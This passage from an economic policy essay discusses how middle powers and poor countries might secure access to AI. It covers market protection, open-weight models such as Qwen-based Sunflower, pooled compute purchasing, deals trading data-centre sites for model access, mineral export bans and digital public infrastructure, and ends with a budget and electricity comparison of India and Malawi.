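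In 1984 Brazil passed a law reserving its market for small computers to Brazilian companies. They learned to build the machines, but these often cost two or three times as much as foreign ones, and the government gave up the policy in the early 1990s. China did better when it blocked Google and Facebook, partly because its home market was large enough for many Chinese companies to compete with one another.

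Protection works only if the protected firm improves faster than its foreign rivals. Suppose a local firm's costs are twice as high as a foreign competitor's. If its costs fall by 15 percent a year and the competitor's fall by 5 percent, the local firm catches up in about six years. If the competitor's costs fall by 30 percent a year, the local firm never catches up. Leicht raises this objection to the idea that middle powers could shelter an AI industry and reopen later, as South Korea did with its factories. South Korea was growing faster than the outside world, whereas ageing European countries are not. The objection applies less to India, which is young and growing quickly, but AI prices have been falling faster than steel or car prices ever did.

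Since 1995, World Trade Organization rules have banned subsidies that depend on exports for all but the poorest countries, and India lost a case over such subsidies in 2019. A government could instead test local AI companies against foreign ones by paying only for software that does better than a free open-weight model on, for example, the records of its own hospitals.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz doubt that poor countries will still be able to develop through exports. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they expect AI to reduce the need for labour and raw materials, which are most of what poor countries sell, and to concentrate profits in a few dominant companies. Because the losers' governments would be unable to tax many of the winners, Korinek and Stiglitz want international rules as well as domestic taxes and investment.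 They favour stronger competition policy against dominant technology companies, taxes that reach multinational profits, intellectual-property rules that let poorer countries use new technology cheaply, and a larger say for those countries in how the rules are written. These changes would need the agreement of some governments whose own companies would lose from them.

Their other main proposal is to steer invention towards technology that makes workers more useful, such as software that helps a nurse diagnose illness. A poor country has little influence over what Californian companies invent, but donors could have more. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to make them in large quantities. Donors could make a similar promise to pay for AI that works well in African languages.

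### Running open-weight models at home

A country that already has a model on its own machines can keep using it during a cut-off like that of June 2026. African developers choose open-weight models mainly for more ordinary reasons (Munga 2026, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*). Ugandan developers built Sunflower, a model for the country's many languages, from Qwen 3, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. For newer work they used Google's Gemma. Its smaller versions cost about the same to train, need less compute to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which is important where many people can't read.

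Munga concludes that these developers are choosing what China offers, not China itself. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, people have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 derived from Google's. Qwen models have been downloaded nearly one billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). These counts include many experiments that nobody uses, so they are better evidence that developers have access to the models than that clinics or farms benefit from them.

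Running a model costs much less than training one. A server with eight AI chips costs roughly 300,000 dollars and can serve many people with a model as small as Sunflower. The strongest open-weight models need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Five of these servers, costing about 1.5 million dollars in total, would be enough to load it. Almost any government could afford that, though serving millions of people would cost far more.

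The supply of new models is less secure. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that China is moving towards a system where companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for the most capable ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (OECD, 2026) reports that regulators had already consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about stricter controls. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which the American think tank CNAS saw as a possible shift away from open weights.

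Other suppliers could also stop publishing their models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built at least partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. It warns that many national projects would need a new model to build on if Meta stopped publishing its best models.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* objects that relying uncritically on Chinese weights only replaces one dependency with another. That is true of future models, but the dependency is milder than relying on a subscription. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Sunflower would still work as well as it does now, and its developers could train a different base model on the Ugandan language data they have collected. Local copies give the least protection in cybersecurity, where an old model soon falls behind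 the attackers' tools.

### Sharing compute and buying together

A country that buys its own chips has to use them heavily to save money over renting. Over four years, a 300,000-dollar server with eight chips costs about 1.07 dollars per chip per hour of use if it runs constantly, and 5.35 dollars if it runs a fifth of the time, before electricity and staff. Renting a chip from a cloud company has lately cost a few dollars an hour. A ministry that needs AI only in office hours is therefore better off renting, unless it can share its machines with universities, companies or neighbouring countries.

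Africa has the beginnings of such a system. In 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced plans to put about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, and to rent them to customers across the continent. This suits small countries because they don't need to supply the capital. But the chips are American, so the US government could restrict sales of replacements, and a host government could give its own users priority in a shortage.

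Governments that build shared facilities themselves often quarrel over where to put them and who pays. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a project meant to create a shared European cloud. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and launch customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A shared African or South Asian computing centre would probably need an owner like Airbus, with customers committed in advance.

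Countries can also negotiate as a group without building anything. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization has run a fund that pools vaccine purchases for Latin American and Caribbean countries, which gets small countries better prices than they could get alone. A similar fund for AI would cost its members little and could ask for lower prices, the right to move data to another supplier, and advance notice of any cut-off.

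Joint purchasing is weakest when supplies run short. COVAX, the programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It did not deliver its billionth until January 2022, because rich countries had signed contracts earlier and some manufacturing countries had stopped exports. If American companies ran short of compute, or the US government reserved the best models for its own citizens, a purchasing group of poor countries would be in much the same position.

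### Trading sites and power for access

American AI developers are short of suitable sites and electricity, and many Americans object to data centres near their homes. Leicht therefore wants middle powers to offer land, electricity, money or political support for American-owned data centres, and to demand guaranteed access to frontier models in return. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said this access should at least match what American commercial customers get. He thinks the US government would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing capacity that American companies had already paid for.

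The history of mining gives his argument some support. Foreign companies often had the advantage while they were deciding where to invest, and lost it once they had put money into mines and wells that they couldn't move. Host governments then raised taxes or nationalised the property. But a mine can produce for decades, while AI chips go out of date in about five years. A host government that seized a data centre would have ageing machines, no right to the best models and no supplier of spare parts. It has bargaining power only while the company still wants to install new chips there.

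The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the bargain for Europe. She is answering a later version of Leicht's plan, in which European manufacturers would combine their industrial data and expertise with American models. Leicht expects each side to need the other too much to exploit it. Caffarra thinks that once a factory couldn't run without the model, American companies would control the combined system and keep the profits, as they already do in cloud computing. To avoid this, she thinks Europe has to build its own computing infrastructure.

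Leicht accepts that countries would be dependent, paying heavily for access and submitting to American power, but argues that a country that cut itself off would become poorer and weaker still. He and Caffarra disagree mainly about whether the customer could keep a fair share of the gains, which depends a good deal on what else it could buy. Suppose a frontier model saves a factory 10 million dollars a year. A supplier with no competitor could charge nearly all of that. If a free open-weight model would save the factory 7 million, the supplier could charge only about 3 million before the factory switched. A country that wants to trade for access therefore has good reason to maintain a fallback, even one it hardly uses. Caffarra's warning is strongest where a company has rebuilt its machines and trained its staff around one supplier, because switching is then expensive even if the alternative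 is free.

Few developing countries have enough electricity to offer AI companies. Ethiopia might, because it opened a 5,150-megawatt dam in September 2025. But roughly half of Ethiopians have no electricity, and a government that sold the dam's power to an American AI company would have to justify that to them.

### Holding something the leaders need

Leicht also advises countries to become good at whatever stays scarce as AI improves. For a few, that means parts of the chip supply chain, while others could make robots and medicines (he mentions India's biotechnology industry). Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers can gain influence by forming trusted partnerships around complementary strengths instead of pursuing AI independence they can't achieve. Building such strengths takes years of training and investment,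 and machines may eventually do the work, but the skills are useful even if they bring no bargaining power.

Restricting mineral exports can bring faster results. Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer, banned raw ore exports in 2020 to make companies refine the ore locally. Its exports of nickel products rose roughly tenfold within a few years, although Chinese companies own most of the refineries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled.

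High prices also encourage buyers to find substitutes. Nearly half of new electric-car batteries already contain no cobalt. A poor government also might not use its minerals to get AI. Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025 mainly to gain security, because it was fighting rebels in the east. China has a much stronger position than the countries that mine the ore, because it refines many of the minerals and makes the magnets and batteries that robots need. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as the default supplier of equipment for connected factories in the Global South, so a country that avoids depending on American models could still depend on Chinese machines.

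### Building public digital systems

India has gone furthest in building digital systems that any company can use. Its Unified Payments Interface, which began in 2016, lets people move money instantly between accounts at different banks, using whichever app they like. In August 2025 it handled more than 20 billion payments. The government applies a similar idea to language through Bhashini, which pays for speech and text data in Indian languages, including data that few companies could collect profitably. Developers can build services on the results.

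Foreign companies can still have a large share of the business on these systems. PhonePe, which Walmart controls, and Google Pay handle more than four-fifths of the payments. But an Indian organisation runs the network and sets the rules, so customers could move to another app without changing banks. Public rules for AI services could protect customers in the same way, by requiring that their records and instructions work with several models.

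A small country can borrow much of this. Ethiopia, Morocco and the Philippines have used MOSIP, an open-source identity system developed at an Indian university, and Namibia has an agreement with India to build a payments network like India's. Even when the software is free, a country still needs officials to run it. A badly designed identity system can also shut people out of food rations or make surveillance easier, as critics of India's system have long complained.

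### Electricity, connections and schools

Electricity, internet connections and education cost more and take longer than any of these options, but they are useful whatever happens to AI. The share of Rwandan households with electricity rose from about 6 percent in 2009 to roughly 80 percent in 2024, many through small solar systems. Rwanda was among the world's poorest countries when it began, so low income alone doesn't prevent rapid progress, though donors paid for much of the work.

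A small solar system can charge a phone and light a room but can't power a mill or a refrigerator for vaccines. Connecting people to the internet has little effect if they can't afford data or read what is on the screen. Schools matter for the same reason they did in Allen's standard model, but a government that invests in them now will wait ten years or more for the benefit.

### Choosing without knowing how AI will develop

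The best mix depends partly on how AI progresses. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes four scenarios based on how fast the best models improve and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between those models and cheap or open alternatives. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

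In Chokepoint World, progress is rapid and the gap is large. American companies learn to prevent distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and Washington restricts the strongest systems. Middle powers then need something that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think such leverage would help in almost every scenario, and most in the dangerous ones. If the gap stayed small, countries could get nearly equal models elsewhere, and skill in using them would matter more. The spending that speeds up progress may also widen the gap.

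Brookings, another American think tank, proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others keep alternatives at selected layers of AI technology, which it calls modular sovereignty. They would share data centres and large training runs, develop AI for robots and industry, and buy from one another. They would concentrate on ports, hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers care who controls the system, because competing with China on price would fail. This would cost an estimated several hundred billion dollars over several years. Even then the group would be far from independent. For example, Noetra, Japan's project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

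Governments may also face pressure to choose between the United States and China. In July 2026 China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 founding members. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning countries that they couldn't combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. In *US-China AI Competition*, Hass (2025) recommends that Southeast Asian countries keep using technology from both powers. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that countries that prepare too late may accept Chinese-built infrastructure on poor terms because they need it urgently.

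Most of the advice for middle powers does not apply to low-income countries. They have no equivalent of ASML, their governments buy too little to support a new industry, and they rarely have enough electricity for a large data centre. Leicht proposes letting employers dismiss workers quickly while giving those workers generous temporary benefits and retraining, but this requires formal employment and a government that can pay. In many low-income countries, around nine in ten workers have no formal job. Leicht notes that such countries are less likely to make the mistakes he fears because they usually lack strategic assets to misuse. Their choices are mostly about adoption, aid and the basic services that AI needs.

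### Two countries compared

India and Malawi have very different options. The rounded figures below come from official budgets and power statistics for about 2025 and from World Bank electricity access data. Dollar figures use official exchange rates, which overstate what Malawi's budget can buy abroad.

| | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.45 billion | 22 million |
| People with electricity (percent) | 99 | 16 |
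| Generating capacity (megawatts) | 500,000 | 550 |
| Generating capacity per person (watts) | 345 | 25 |
| Central government budget (dollars) | 590 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Budget for one year, per person (dollars) | 407 | 209 |

India can use nearly all the options at once. In 2024 its government approved about 1.25 billion dollars for AI over five years, or roughly 0.04 percent of its budget each year. By late 2025 the programme offered researchers and companies more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of under a dollar an hour each. Running all of them would take about 50 megawatts, a ten-thousandth of the country's generating capacity. The government also assigned 4,096 advanced chips for six months to Sarvam, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages. At 2 dollars an hour per chip, this would cost about 36 million dollars.

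India can't match the frontier this way. Spending 1 percent of its central budget on AI would come to 5.9 billion dollars a year, while Brookings expects five American companies to make more than 700 billion in capital investments in 2026. A more realistic goal is to have models good enough to fall back on, and to bargain for better ones. India has enough customers to bargain. In 2021 its central bank barred Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers until it complied with a rule on keeping payment data in the country, which it did within a year. Google and Microsoft have together promised more than 30 billion dollars for data centres and other AI investment in India, which gives the government a chance to ask for guaranteed access.

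But India's size doesn't make it safe. India dropped its tax on online advertising while it was trying to avoid American tariffs. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A fallback is useful in such a case only if the company has already tested it and can switch to it within days.

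Malawi could not host a large data centre, because a one-gigawatt campus would need almost twice the output of all the country's power stations. Most of these stations are on a single river, and in 2022 a storm disabled one that supplied about a third of the country's electricity. The planned Mpatamanga dam would add about 358 megawatts and cost more than 1 billion dollars. If connecting a household cost 500 dollars, connecting the roughly four million households without electricity would cost around 2 billion dollars, nearly half of the government's annual budget.

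Compared with this, AI itself is cheap. A $300,000 server would cost less than 0.01% of the budget and draw about 10 kilowatts, and it could run a small model in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language. However, Malawi is very short of foreign currency, and every foreign AI subscription uses dollars that are also needed for fuel, fertiliser and medicine. This shortage favours open-weight models, donor-funded services and shared African data centres that accept local payment.

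Some services in Malawi already reach people without electricity or smartphones. Ulangizi, a chatbot that answers farmers' questions in Chichewa and English, reaches those without smartphones through local advisers who carry one. The government and the charity Imagine Worldwide are supplying schools with solar-charged tablets that teach reading and arithmetic offline. In randomised trials, children who used the tablets learned more than those who did not. At 10 dollars a child per year, serving the roughly 3.8 million pupils in the first four years of school would cost 38 million dollars annually, less than 1 percent of the government's budget.

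Malawi also has large deposits of graphite and rutile, a titanium ore. In October 2025 its government banned the export of raw minerals, hoping to process them at home. Refining takes a lot of electricity, and until Malawi has more, the ban may do little except delay income from the mines.
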